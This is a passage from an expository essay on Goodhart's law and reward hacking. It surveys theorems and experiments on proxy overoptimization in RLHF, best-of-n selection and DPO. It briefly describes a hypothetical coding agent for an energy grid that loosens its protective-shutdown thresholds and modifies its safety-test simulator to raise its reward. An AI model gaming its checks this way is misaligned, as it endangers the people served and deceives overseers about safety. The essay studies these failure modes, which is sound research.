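where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as m grows. The employer's multiplier of 0.8 is the special case with a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0.

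A positive covariance makes selection less productive. If abler applicants tended to be luckier on the day, with c = 1, the multiplier would fall to 0.71. With c = -1 it would rise to 1, because able applicants would tend to be unlucky and would need more ability to reach the same score. A moderate negative covariance improves the hires but lowers the correlation among the top scorers, which makes the test look like a worse measure.

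The formula assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps a + c positive. Without that assumption, stricter selection can lower the goal without limit. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = -1.5, the multiplier is -0.25. But in that case the proxy is already negatively correlated with the goal across all the options before selection, and ordinary data would show this. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal before selection never becomes harmful, however strict the selection.

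The other family has no such safeguard. The goal is exponential with an average of 1, so its minimum is 0. The error depends on the goal in such a way that options with a low goal tend to have large errors. Taken by itself, the error follows a power law with smallest value η and shape k, which means that it exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(k-1). Majka and El-Mhamdi show that

E[G | M > m] ~ (η/m)^(k-1).

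The average goal falls to its minimum, so this is strong Goodhart. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter (larger k), which reverses the pattern for independent errors.

As selection tightens, the average goal can rise substantially before it falls toward its limit. With k = 4 and η = 1, the proxy has a correlation of 0.65 with the goal before selection, which many people would consider respectable. At a threshold of 6, which about 1.2 percent of options pass, the average goal has risen from 1 to 3.6, so someone who had tested the proxy only this far would have good reason to select harder. But the average falls back to about 1.1 at a threshold of 10, which 0.1 percent of options pass, then to 0.35 at 12 and about 0.00004 at 30.

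This kind of reversal does not require heavy tails. Gui and colleagues consider normal errors whose spread depends on the value of the goal. As n grows, best-of-n converges on whichever value of the goal has the largest spread. The chance that an error with standard deviation s reaches a high score m is roughly e^(-m²/2s²), so at high scores a slightly larger s matters more than any advantage in the goal. If bad options have the most variable scores, selection ends up with them. In simulations of this situation, best-of-n did worse than random selection with at most 512 draws. In one of the failing cases, the proxy's rank accuracy, a measure of how well it orders options overall, was still 0.83.

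How soon such a reversal arrives depends on the numbers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats questions with right and wrong answers, where a reward model gives right answers a higher average score but wrong answers a wider spread. With normal scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

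Suppose that right answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones, and that their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 2, the crossover comes at an n of about 7. If it is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 3,000, and if it is 1.2, at about 5 × 10²¹. The theorem implies that selection eventually fails in all three cases, but nobody will ever draw enough answers to see it fail in the third.

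A proxy can even become worse because its errors have shrunk. In an example that Kwa and colleagues give, the goal is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 if the goal lies between -1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If every option had errors of that size, the average goal would rise without limit. With perfect measurement of the very good options, it stalls, since almost every option with an extreme score is now a mediocre one with a large error. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because normal errors still favour the best of the mediocre options.)

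In the worst case, constructed by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet stricter selection drives the average value of the goal to minus infinity. Only the heaviness of the error's tail varies, and it is heaviest for the worst options. An auditor who checked the proxy's bias and spread at each level of the goal would therefore miss the problem.

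### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

AI developers rarely optimize with a threshold alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is supposed to keep the model close to outputs that the reward model scores reliably. Kwa and colleagues asked whether the penalty can do this when the reward is the goal plus an error.

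When errors are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence from the original policy (the rule for choosing outputs) does not guarantee a small average error. For any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, there are policies with an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. Such a policy slightly increases the probability of very rare outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose again that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this to 1 in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 1,500 in average reward. Its divergence is about 0.03 nats, far less than the 0.6 nats of best-of-4. A policy that produces errors above a billion once in 10,000 times gains about 150,000, with a divergence of about 0.005 nats.

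If the goal has a light tail, these policies barely change its average, because their divergence is tiny. The model therefore behaves almost exactly as it did before training, except for an occasional output that the reward model vastly overrates. This result holds even if the goal and the error are not independent. Such policies are impossible when the error is normal, since raising the average of a normal quantity by 15 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 112 nats.

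Kwa and colleagues obtain the opposite result for light-tailed errors that are independent of an unbounded goal. As the developer loosens the penalty, the goal value that the best policy achieves rises without limit. This holds for errors with distributions like the normal, but exponential errors are again a problem, because no best policy exists once the penalty is loose enough.

The negative result shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, perhaps with real progress toward the goal. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, as some developers do. Once the reward is large, a model can raise it with the least added divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset that divergence by giving up some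 quality elsewhere. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

The choice of penalty also matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which depends on a power of the ratio between new and old probabilities and so penalizes making a rare output common much more heavily. The policy that gained 1,500 with a KL divergence of 0.03 nats has a Rényi divergence (of order 2) of nearly 28. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits the average reward for tails as heavy as e^(-√x) and heavier, though their theorem does not extend to power laws. Best-of-n has a similar protection, since it never makes any output more than n times as likely as before. Limiting the proxy reward restricts how much a policy can gain from exploits,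 but it does not ensure that the goal improves.

A developer could also transform the reward, for example by taking its logarithm. This turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which removes the exploits that reach high reward with little KL divergence under a KL penalty. It doesn't help with selection by threshold or best-of-n, because the ranking of the options stays the same. Bounded rewards have drawbacks too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades shares, where large gains and losses are part of the goal. If its reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, the system has no reason to avoid larger ones.

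### A conditional law

These theorems hold without exception under their stated conditions, but even the direction of the effect depends on those conditions. When M = G + error, selecting for high M can lead to unlimited improvement in G, a plateau, a return to the average or the worst possible outcome. The result depends on the tails of the distributions of G and the error, and on how the two depend on each other.

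The coupling between error and true value matters more than heavy tails for arguments about harm. Heavy tails alone can eliminate the whole benefit of optimization, but they cannot make the result worse than a random choice. Deriving rung 5 or 6 from these theorems requires a further premise, such as that bad options have larger or more extreme errors than good ones. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems not to hold in practice, which leaves room for such a premise but does not establish it. Dependence can also improve the result, as the normal case shows.

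It is hard to tell from data which conditions hold. A language model with a limited text length can produce only finitely many outputs, so strictly speaking its rewards always have a light tail. But the result of optimization depends on whether the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that optimization can reach, and ordinary samples contain little information about that range. Gui and colleagues calculate that if two proxies differ only in the top 1 in 10,000 options, the results of best-of-100 can differ by at most 1 percent of the goal's range, even if one proxy goes on to fail completely and the other never does.

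## The case that it is a theorem: omitted values and capable optimizers

In the theorems about tails, selection works on a fixed pool of options, and each option's error is random. A second family of theorems covers optimizers that change the world they act on and whose proxy omits something people value. If the goal is x + y and the proxy counts only x, the error (proxy minus goal) is -y. An optimizer that moves resources from y to x raises both the proxy and the error, and the goal can fall even though chance plays no part.

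### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of features that people value, each with a numerical level. They assume that:

- the goal is a continuous function of all the features and rises whenever any of them rises;
- the proxy is also continuous and rises with every feature it counts, but it omits at least one;
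- the cost of a state is continuous and rises with every feature, and only states within a fixed cost limit are feasible;
- each feature has a lower bound;
- the optimizer can move through the feasible states as it likes, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a single state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. If an omitted feature were still above its lower bound, the optimizer could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then raise the proxy by using those resources on a feature that the proxy includes, so the optimization would not have settled.

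This need not do any harm, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. In the forthcoming *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with the goal x + 2y, the proxy y and the limit x + y ≤ 5. If neither feature can go below zero, the optimizer ends at x = 0 and y = 5, where the goal is 10, its highest feasible value. Minimizing x does no harm here because a unit of y adds twice as much to the goal as a unit of x and uses the same resources.

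Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every incomplete proxy to be arbitrarily harmful. This harm means that, for any level u, however low, and any omitted feature, fully optimizing the proxy takes the goal value to u or below if that feature's lower bound is low enough. The condition is that, for every u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a goal value of at least u form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. (The condition ignores the lower bounds.) Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the resource constraint or is worse than u.

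Diminishing returns satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions. If each additional unit of a feature adds less to the goal relative to the resources it uses, trade-offs that were worthwhile at first eventually stop being worthwhile, but an optimizer given only the proxy keeps making them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The best state within this limit has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the first two features, which are easier to measure. The optimizer then ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. This is worse for a site that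 began with levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7 (a total of 16), but better for one that began with 1, 1, 5 and 5 (a total of 12).

They say their second theorem covers the site, but it doesn't quite fit. The square of a feature rises with the feature only above zero. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so doing so wouldn't help the optimizer. The total ends at 14.1 however low the lower bounds are, so the loss is not arbitrarily large.

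### Too weak and too strong

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, and his main example shows why. The goal is x + y, where x might stand for happiness and y for beauty, and the proxy is x alone. Feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing x alone gives y = 0 and 2^x = 19, so x and the goal are both about 4.25.

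Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where the goal is 6, and the optimizer reduces y only when it has to. At first there are resources to spare, so x rises to 3.58 without any reduction in y, and the goal reaches 6.58. After that, each gain in x requires a larger reduction in y. At (4, 2) the goal is back to 6, and at the end it is 4.25, well below where it started. This is rung 5 of the ladder. But the optimizer has already made 80 percent of the available gain in x by the time it reaches (4, 2), so the whole net loss comes from the last fifth.

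From (2, 2), where the goal is 4, the same optimizer also passes through (4, 2). The goal rises to 6 and then falls to 4.25. This is overoptimization (rung 4), but the world ends up slightly better than it began. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to distinguish the net loss from the net gain.

The result depends on the lower bound on y. If y could go down to -10, the optimizer would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 units of x, and the goal would end at about -5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees a loss if the lower bounds are low enough, but it gives no reason to think they are.

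The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every goal that has a lowest possible value. For instance, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^-(x+y)), which ranks the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The optimizer still moves from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0), and people still prefer the state they started from. But the compactness condition now fails, so the theorem no longer predicts an arbitrarily large loss.

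Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires every feasible state that is best by the goal to have at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Full optimization of the proxy takes all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so under this condition it cannot reach a best state. The condition holds in the example from any starting point, but it implies only that the result could have been better.

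*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is now above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present state. Under this condition, full optimization of the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but fails at (2, 2). Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. If the significance of its papers fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for the loss.

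These conditions seem better than compactness, but they show how little the mathematics contributes. The proof of harm has two steps: the omitted feature goes to its minimum, and all such states are worse than the present. The second step is the Actual Balance assumption itself. It is very plausible for some features, such as breathable air, and less so for others, so people have to judge it case by case.

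Actual Balance also doesn't determine how large the loss is. It depends only on how the goal ranks the states, which Neth counts as an advantage, since people may be able to rank states without measuring their value. But the same ranking is compatible with very different losses. The move from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) lowers the goal by 1.75 out of 6 on the original scale, but only from 0.998 to 0.986 on the scale from 0 to 1. An argument for catastrophe (rung 6) therefore needs information about the size of the loss, which Actual Balance doesn't provide.

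All these results also concern the end point of optimization. Neth notes that they give no rate of convergence, so we can't use them to predict how much optimization is too much. In his example, an optimizer that stopped at (4, 2) would have done no net harm from either starting point.

### Costs that fall, and proxies that change

The most common objection to the model is that it assumes the trade-offs from which its conclusions follow. A referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote in a published review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". The referee also restated each theorem in plain prose, and the second, restated this way, is close to a tautology: moving arbitrarily far can do arbitrary harm unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing harm.

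If the goal and the resources used both rise with every feature, improving an omitted feature always takes resources that could have raised the proxy. In reality, improving a feature sometimes saves resources. A factory owner who maximizes output and cares nothing for the workers' health may still protect it, because sick workers produce less. We can model this with x as output and y as health by keeping the goal x + y and changing Neth's limit to 2^x + (y - 2)² ≤ 20. Improving health now saves resources up to y = 2 and uses them only beyond that, so an owner who maximizes x ends with health at 2 instead of 0. Starting from (3, 3), this raises the goal from 6 to 6.3, whereas it fell to 4.25 under the original limit. The best feasible value is about 8.5.

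The model also lets the optimizer adjust each feature separately. Many things people value tend to rise and fall together, and increasing one while another collapses may take considerable skill. A weak optimizer might therefore improve the omitted features by accident, while a stronger one might find a way to increase the included features while reducing the omitted ones.

Another assumption is that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a person can keep revising it, the goal can improve steadily. The person has to compare the features' sensitivities, meaning how much a little more of each would add to the goal per unit of cost. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, y has four times the sensitivity of x, so the person should tell the optimizer to raise y and lower x. Under some further assumptions about the shapes of the goal and the cost, the process converges on the best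 feasible state if the proxy always consists of the most and the least sensitive features and the optimizer holds all the others constant.

Neth objects that anyone who could measure every feature's sensitivity would already know the goal and would hardly need a proxy. Another NeurIPS referee made the same point and added that holding the other features constant can itself be harmful. If a tree is growing and the proxy does not include its height, the optimizer would have to keep cutting it back. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This more modest approach requires only a sense of whether the goal is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to judge when the damage is delayed or has several possible causes.

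### Almost every proxy can be hacked

So far the proxy has had a specific fault. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimize. They call a goal and a proxy *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, a change of policy that raises the proxy never lowers the goal.

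In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because the proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

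The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can randomize. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, every day, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. The first robot scores 1 point a day on the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If policies can randomize freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the goal does and those that rank all policies equally, which are useless. To see why, we can represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so policies with the same expected reward form a flat layer, and the goal and the proxy each have a stack of parallel layers. If the stacks are tilted relative to each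 other, however slightly, then from any point inside the space there is a small step that raises the proxy's expected reward and lowers the goal's.

Because the step can be arbitrarily small, the result applies to any set of policies that includes a small region of the space. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or almost deterministic, therefore doesn't help. The opposite holds for finite sets of policies. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so if the robot can use only those, every goal has an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to it, unless all the policies amount to the same behaviour.

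Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability sets a very demanding standard for proxies. Suppose that a proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen. It is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic on 995 days out of 1,000 above cleaning the kitchen every day. But the owner loses only 0.005 points a day from this mistake, and a robot that maximizes the proxy cleans all three rooms, as the owner wants. The definition also counts harmless mistakes, such as a low score for a dishwashing robot that neglects the dishes and solves climate change. The theorem therefore removes a guarantee of safety but does not place the proxy on any rung of the ladder.

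Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how bad the result could be. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, each with a value from 0 to 1. Researchers can ensure that an AI system's values agree with human values on all but a fraction β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect and value some states more than others, a proxy can meet this condition and still lead to the worst state, provided β allows at least one mistake.

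The proof only requires placing the proxy's error where it does the most harm. In one example, a system controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting makes two trains collide. A proxy that values the first three correctly but the collision at 1 is wrong about only one setting, yet a system that maximizes it will cause the collision.

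The theorem is about what could pass the test, and a typical mistake does less harm. If someone picked one of the four settings at random and gave it a random value between 0 and 1, the system would cause the collision only 2.5 percent of the time and would still choose the best setting 75 percent of the time. But a large world can contain many random mistakes. If the best state is worth 0.9 and 50 other states have random values, the chance that none of them outranks the best is only 0.5 percent, so a powerful optimizer will almost certainly choose a state it has misjudged. If the mistakes fall at random, though, that state is as likely to be good as any other.

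### How many bits a safe proxy needs

An ordinary state of the world could still be terrible, if most possible states are. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from this idea and considers proxies that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In its model, danger comes from competence. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

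They compare two values. The first is the value of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the goal or the environment, which they treat as roughly the status quo. The second is the value that results when a capable agent that knows the environment maximizes a reward function unrelated to the goal. They assume the second is far lower, choose a safety threshold, t, between the two, and ask how much information about the goal a proxy must contain for the agent's average result to reach t.

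Let b be the value from maximizing an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which means the probability that a capable agent could bring that outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem is

bits ≥ (1/a) × [t·log₂(t/b) + (1 - t)·log₂((1 - t)/(1 - b))].

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b. If a is one in a million, t is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the expression is about 2.33, so a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

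Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case first, and these numbers make it easier to follow.

1. Suppose that each outcome is safe with probability 0.01 and attainable with probability one in a million, all independently. This is the same as giving each outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000 and then drawing one label. Only the outcomes with that label are attainable.
2. The designer has to fix the proxy before the draw. Afterwards, the agent chooses whichever outcome the proxy ranks highest among those with the right label. The proxy has therefore made a million choices in advance, one for each label.
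3. Without information about the goal, each choice would be safe with probability 0.01. Raising that probability to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits.
4. The choices concern different outcomes, whose values are independent, so information about one is no help with another. The bits add up to 2.33 million. Making some choices safer than others does not reduce the total, because each further improvement costs more than the last.

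This result is stronger than the previous two because it shows that every proxy with too little information fails on average. Skalse and colleagues, and Cross and colleagues, show only that harmful policies or proxies exist.

2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. If a designer conveys the goal by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice supplies at most one bit, so the designer must make at least 2.3 million choices. That is a lot of work, but a large company could do it. The total is inversely proportional to attainability, so an attainability of one in a billion would require 2.3 billion choices, which is hardly practical. The formula gives only a lower bound, so a designer who supplied this many bits might still fail.

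Marklund and colleagues discuss an example with much larger numbers, a coding agent for a company that runs an energy grid. Its proxy rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests, so it loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and modifies the simulator. The designer could rule out this failure, but there are too many others to list. An outcome in this example is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

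The estimate of terabytes seems to confuse the information needed to find some safe outcome with the information needed to describe one in full, which can be far greater. The expression in brackets depends on the first. If one outcome in 100 is safe, fewer than 7 bits are enough to point to a safe one, however long its description is. The expression also grows very slowly as b shrinks. With t at 0.5, it is only 9 bits when b is one in a million, and b would have to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion) for it to reach a terabyte. Safe outcomes may be that rare, since most conceivable records of the future are gibberish. But a short rule could exclude the gibberish, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

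### Are values independent across outcomes?

The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. If that were true, two futures that differed by a single line in a log file would have unrelated values, and nobody could use examples to learn what people want.

This assumption is a large part of why the number is so high. No proxy needs more information about the goal than the goal contains. Suppose human values were a weighted sum of 1,000 known features, with each weight specified to 20 bits. Then 20,000 bits would be enough to state the goal exactly, which is less than 1 percent of the 2.3 million bits the formula gives. Human values are surely more complicated, but the theorem can require 2.3 million bits only if the goal contains at least that much information.

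Marklund and colleagues recognize the problem and partly relax the assumption. They divide outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the probability that the agent can reach the most attainable cell. They argue that this probability need not be higher than before. In a deterministic environment, if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, reaching the cell is as hard as reaching one of its members.

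But the result depends heavily on that condition. Suppose a cell contains 3 million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is 95 percent, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.5 bits.

One such cell is enough, because the formula uses the most attainable one. A candidate is the set of futures in which the agent switches itself off and people carry on as before. Some future of this kind is attainable in almost any environment. A proxy that rewarded only this would be safe and take very little information to specify, but it would be useless. Anyone who argues that safety requires an enormous number of bits therefore has to explain why no large, easily reached set of futures is known to be acceptable. Marklund and colleagues call their relaxation extreme and leave more realistic kinds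 of generalization to later work.

The theorem also assumes that the attainable outcomes carry no information about what the designer values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give reasons to doubt this. People have changed the world to suit their preferences, and those preferences evolved to fit what the world provides, such as oxygen. An agent that knows its environment well could infer a good deal about what people want. In their March paper, Marklund and colleagues also mention that an agent might learn about the goal from its environment, or by asking questions and getting feedback as it works. The bound does not cover such agents, because it applies only to a proxy that the designer fixes in advance.

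### Limited optimizers

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some level of optimization pressure with which the agent does better than the status quo.

To model limited pressure, they start from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the goal or the environment. The agent maximizes the proxy multiplied by λ, minus the KL divergence from a random choice among these policies. A small λ keeps the agent close to the random choice, and a large one lets it maximize the proxy within this set. The only condition is that some of the policies may in fact be better than others. A proxy with a little information about which ones are better can then shift the agent slightly towards them.

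This fits Neth's example, where the first part of the optimization improved the goal from both starting points. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, without identifying them, and with very little information the improvement could be tiny. A designer who already has a proxy would still need some other way to find the point where optimizing it further starts to harm the goal.

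### What counts as a catastrophe

The word "catastrophic", or something close to it, describes quite different results in these theorems. Cross and colleagues mean the worst possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses can exceed any amount if the lower bounds allow it. In the March paper, Marklund and colleagues mean any result below their safety threshold, which can be anywhere up to the status quo, so a very small loss can count as catastrophic.

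In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe more carefully, by comparing a result with two values. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They define it using the simplest probability distribution over courses of events that is independent of the goal, where "simplest" means describable by the shortest computer program. A result is η-catastrophic if it is at least a fraction η of the way down from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

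Marklund and colleagues illustrate the scale with the computer game Minecraft, in which a player might spend years building a city. If a random arrangement of blocks or empty air replaced the city, almost everything the player had built would be gone. That outcome has the orthogonal value, which is far from the worst case. For a player with a phobia of spiders, the worst case might be a city of giant spiders. They think a fall to the orthogonal value matches the usual worry about AI, that a system might destroy what people value as a side effect, without intending to harm them.

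The new definition replaces one they had used in an early version of the March paper. The earlier definition was based on what a highly capable agent would achieve by maximizing a reward unrelated to human preferences. They now call it problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment. The bound of 2.3 million bits uses the older reference point, so it does not automatically carry over to the new scale.

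The new scale also applies to simpler models. Suppose the orthogonal state in Neth's example is (0, 0), where the goal is 0. The fall from 6 to 4.25 is then 0.29-catastrophic, even though the optimizer has eliminated one of the two things people valued.

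## The case that it is an empirical regularity: measured overoptimization of reward models

The theorems start from assumptions about a proxy's error or what it leaves out. Researchers can also build a proxy, optimize it harder and harder, and measure what happens to the goal. If the goal followed the same kind of curve each time, and the curve accurately predicted new cases, Goodhart's law would be an empirical regularity. Most measurements of this kind concern reward models, and most follow the design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022.

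### A reward model in place of people

A reward model is a proxy for human approval. Measuring that approval directly would mean paying people to judge answers at every level of optimization pressure, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a second, "gold" reward model, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and defined its score as the goal. They used its scores to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these comparisons. A company trains a reward model on people's choices in much the same way, but the experimenters could also look up the true score of any answer, which a company can't do.

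They optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge". Best-of-100 chose a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to -0.34. Results for single questions vary erratically, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

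### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the average gold score minus the average before optimization. The fitted curves are:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α - βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α - β log d).

The square root makes d behave like a distance, because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. α mostly determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how soon it starts to fall. Both vary from proxy to proxy, so the experimenters have to estimate them from data.

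As an example with invented constants, suppose that α is 0.6 and β is 0.15. The best-of-n curve then gives these values:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is α - 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β. In the example, that is a distance of 2, or a divergence of 4 nats, and the height of the peak is α²/4β, or 0.6. The curve returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β - 1), and the curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. With best-of-n and these constants, a developer would have to generate 24 million answers to each question to get back to zero, where rung 5 begins, a practical limit that reinforcement learning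 does not have.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is a demanding test, because a summary of past failures would not be enough to make such a prediction. In the example, someone with data up to n = 1,000 would have seen the gold score fall only from 0.60 to 0.57, and would have had to predict a further fall to 0.40.

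The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is a little weaker. Constants estimated at low divergences gave good predictions at higher ones, but the researchers had chosen the formula after seeing the data. They had also tried other formulas, which extrapolated worse or needed a third constant. The chosen formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start. Neither formula can be right at very high divergences, because both fall without limit, whereas a language model with a limited text length has a worst possible answer. The curves describe the region around the peak and do not reliably predict the result of very strong optimization.

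### What moves the breaking point

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy and β fell as proxies grew, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a proxy from its size.

More data helped too, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

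The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though a more capable model might be expected to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger model gained less because it was better to begin with. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the finding about size rests on only two sizes.

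A KL penalty did not help much either. It made training settle at a lower divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty, so stopping earlier would have given the same result.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal effect, since optimization makes answers increasingly unlike the ones the proxy was trained on. On this reading, β measures how inaccurate the proxy is on unfamiliar answers.

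### Methods without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), adjusts a language model directly to make the answers people preferred more likely and those they rejected less likely. DPO still has a proxy to overoptimize, an implicit reward equal to the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and varied the strength of the KL penalty. Instead of using a gold score, they had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell with all three methods. When the penalty was weak, it often peaked after only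 a quarter of the training data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all with IPO.

Size therefore mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues' language models. This may be because the language model also serves as its own reward model under these methods, so a larger language model is also a larger reward model.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But Rafailov and colleagues also report that a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Their data therefore support a hump but don't favour either formula. *RePO* (2025) also fitted the reinforcement learning formula, after replacing the KL divergence with the average margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers. A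 curve with two adjustable constants can fit many different humps, so these fits are much weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

### Does the goal fall or only level off?

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* draws the general conclusion from this research that too much training on a flawed score will eventually lower a model's actual quality. Recent experiments have had more mixed results.

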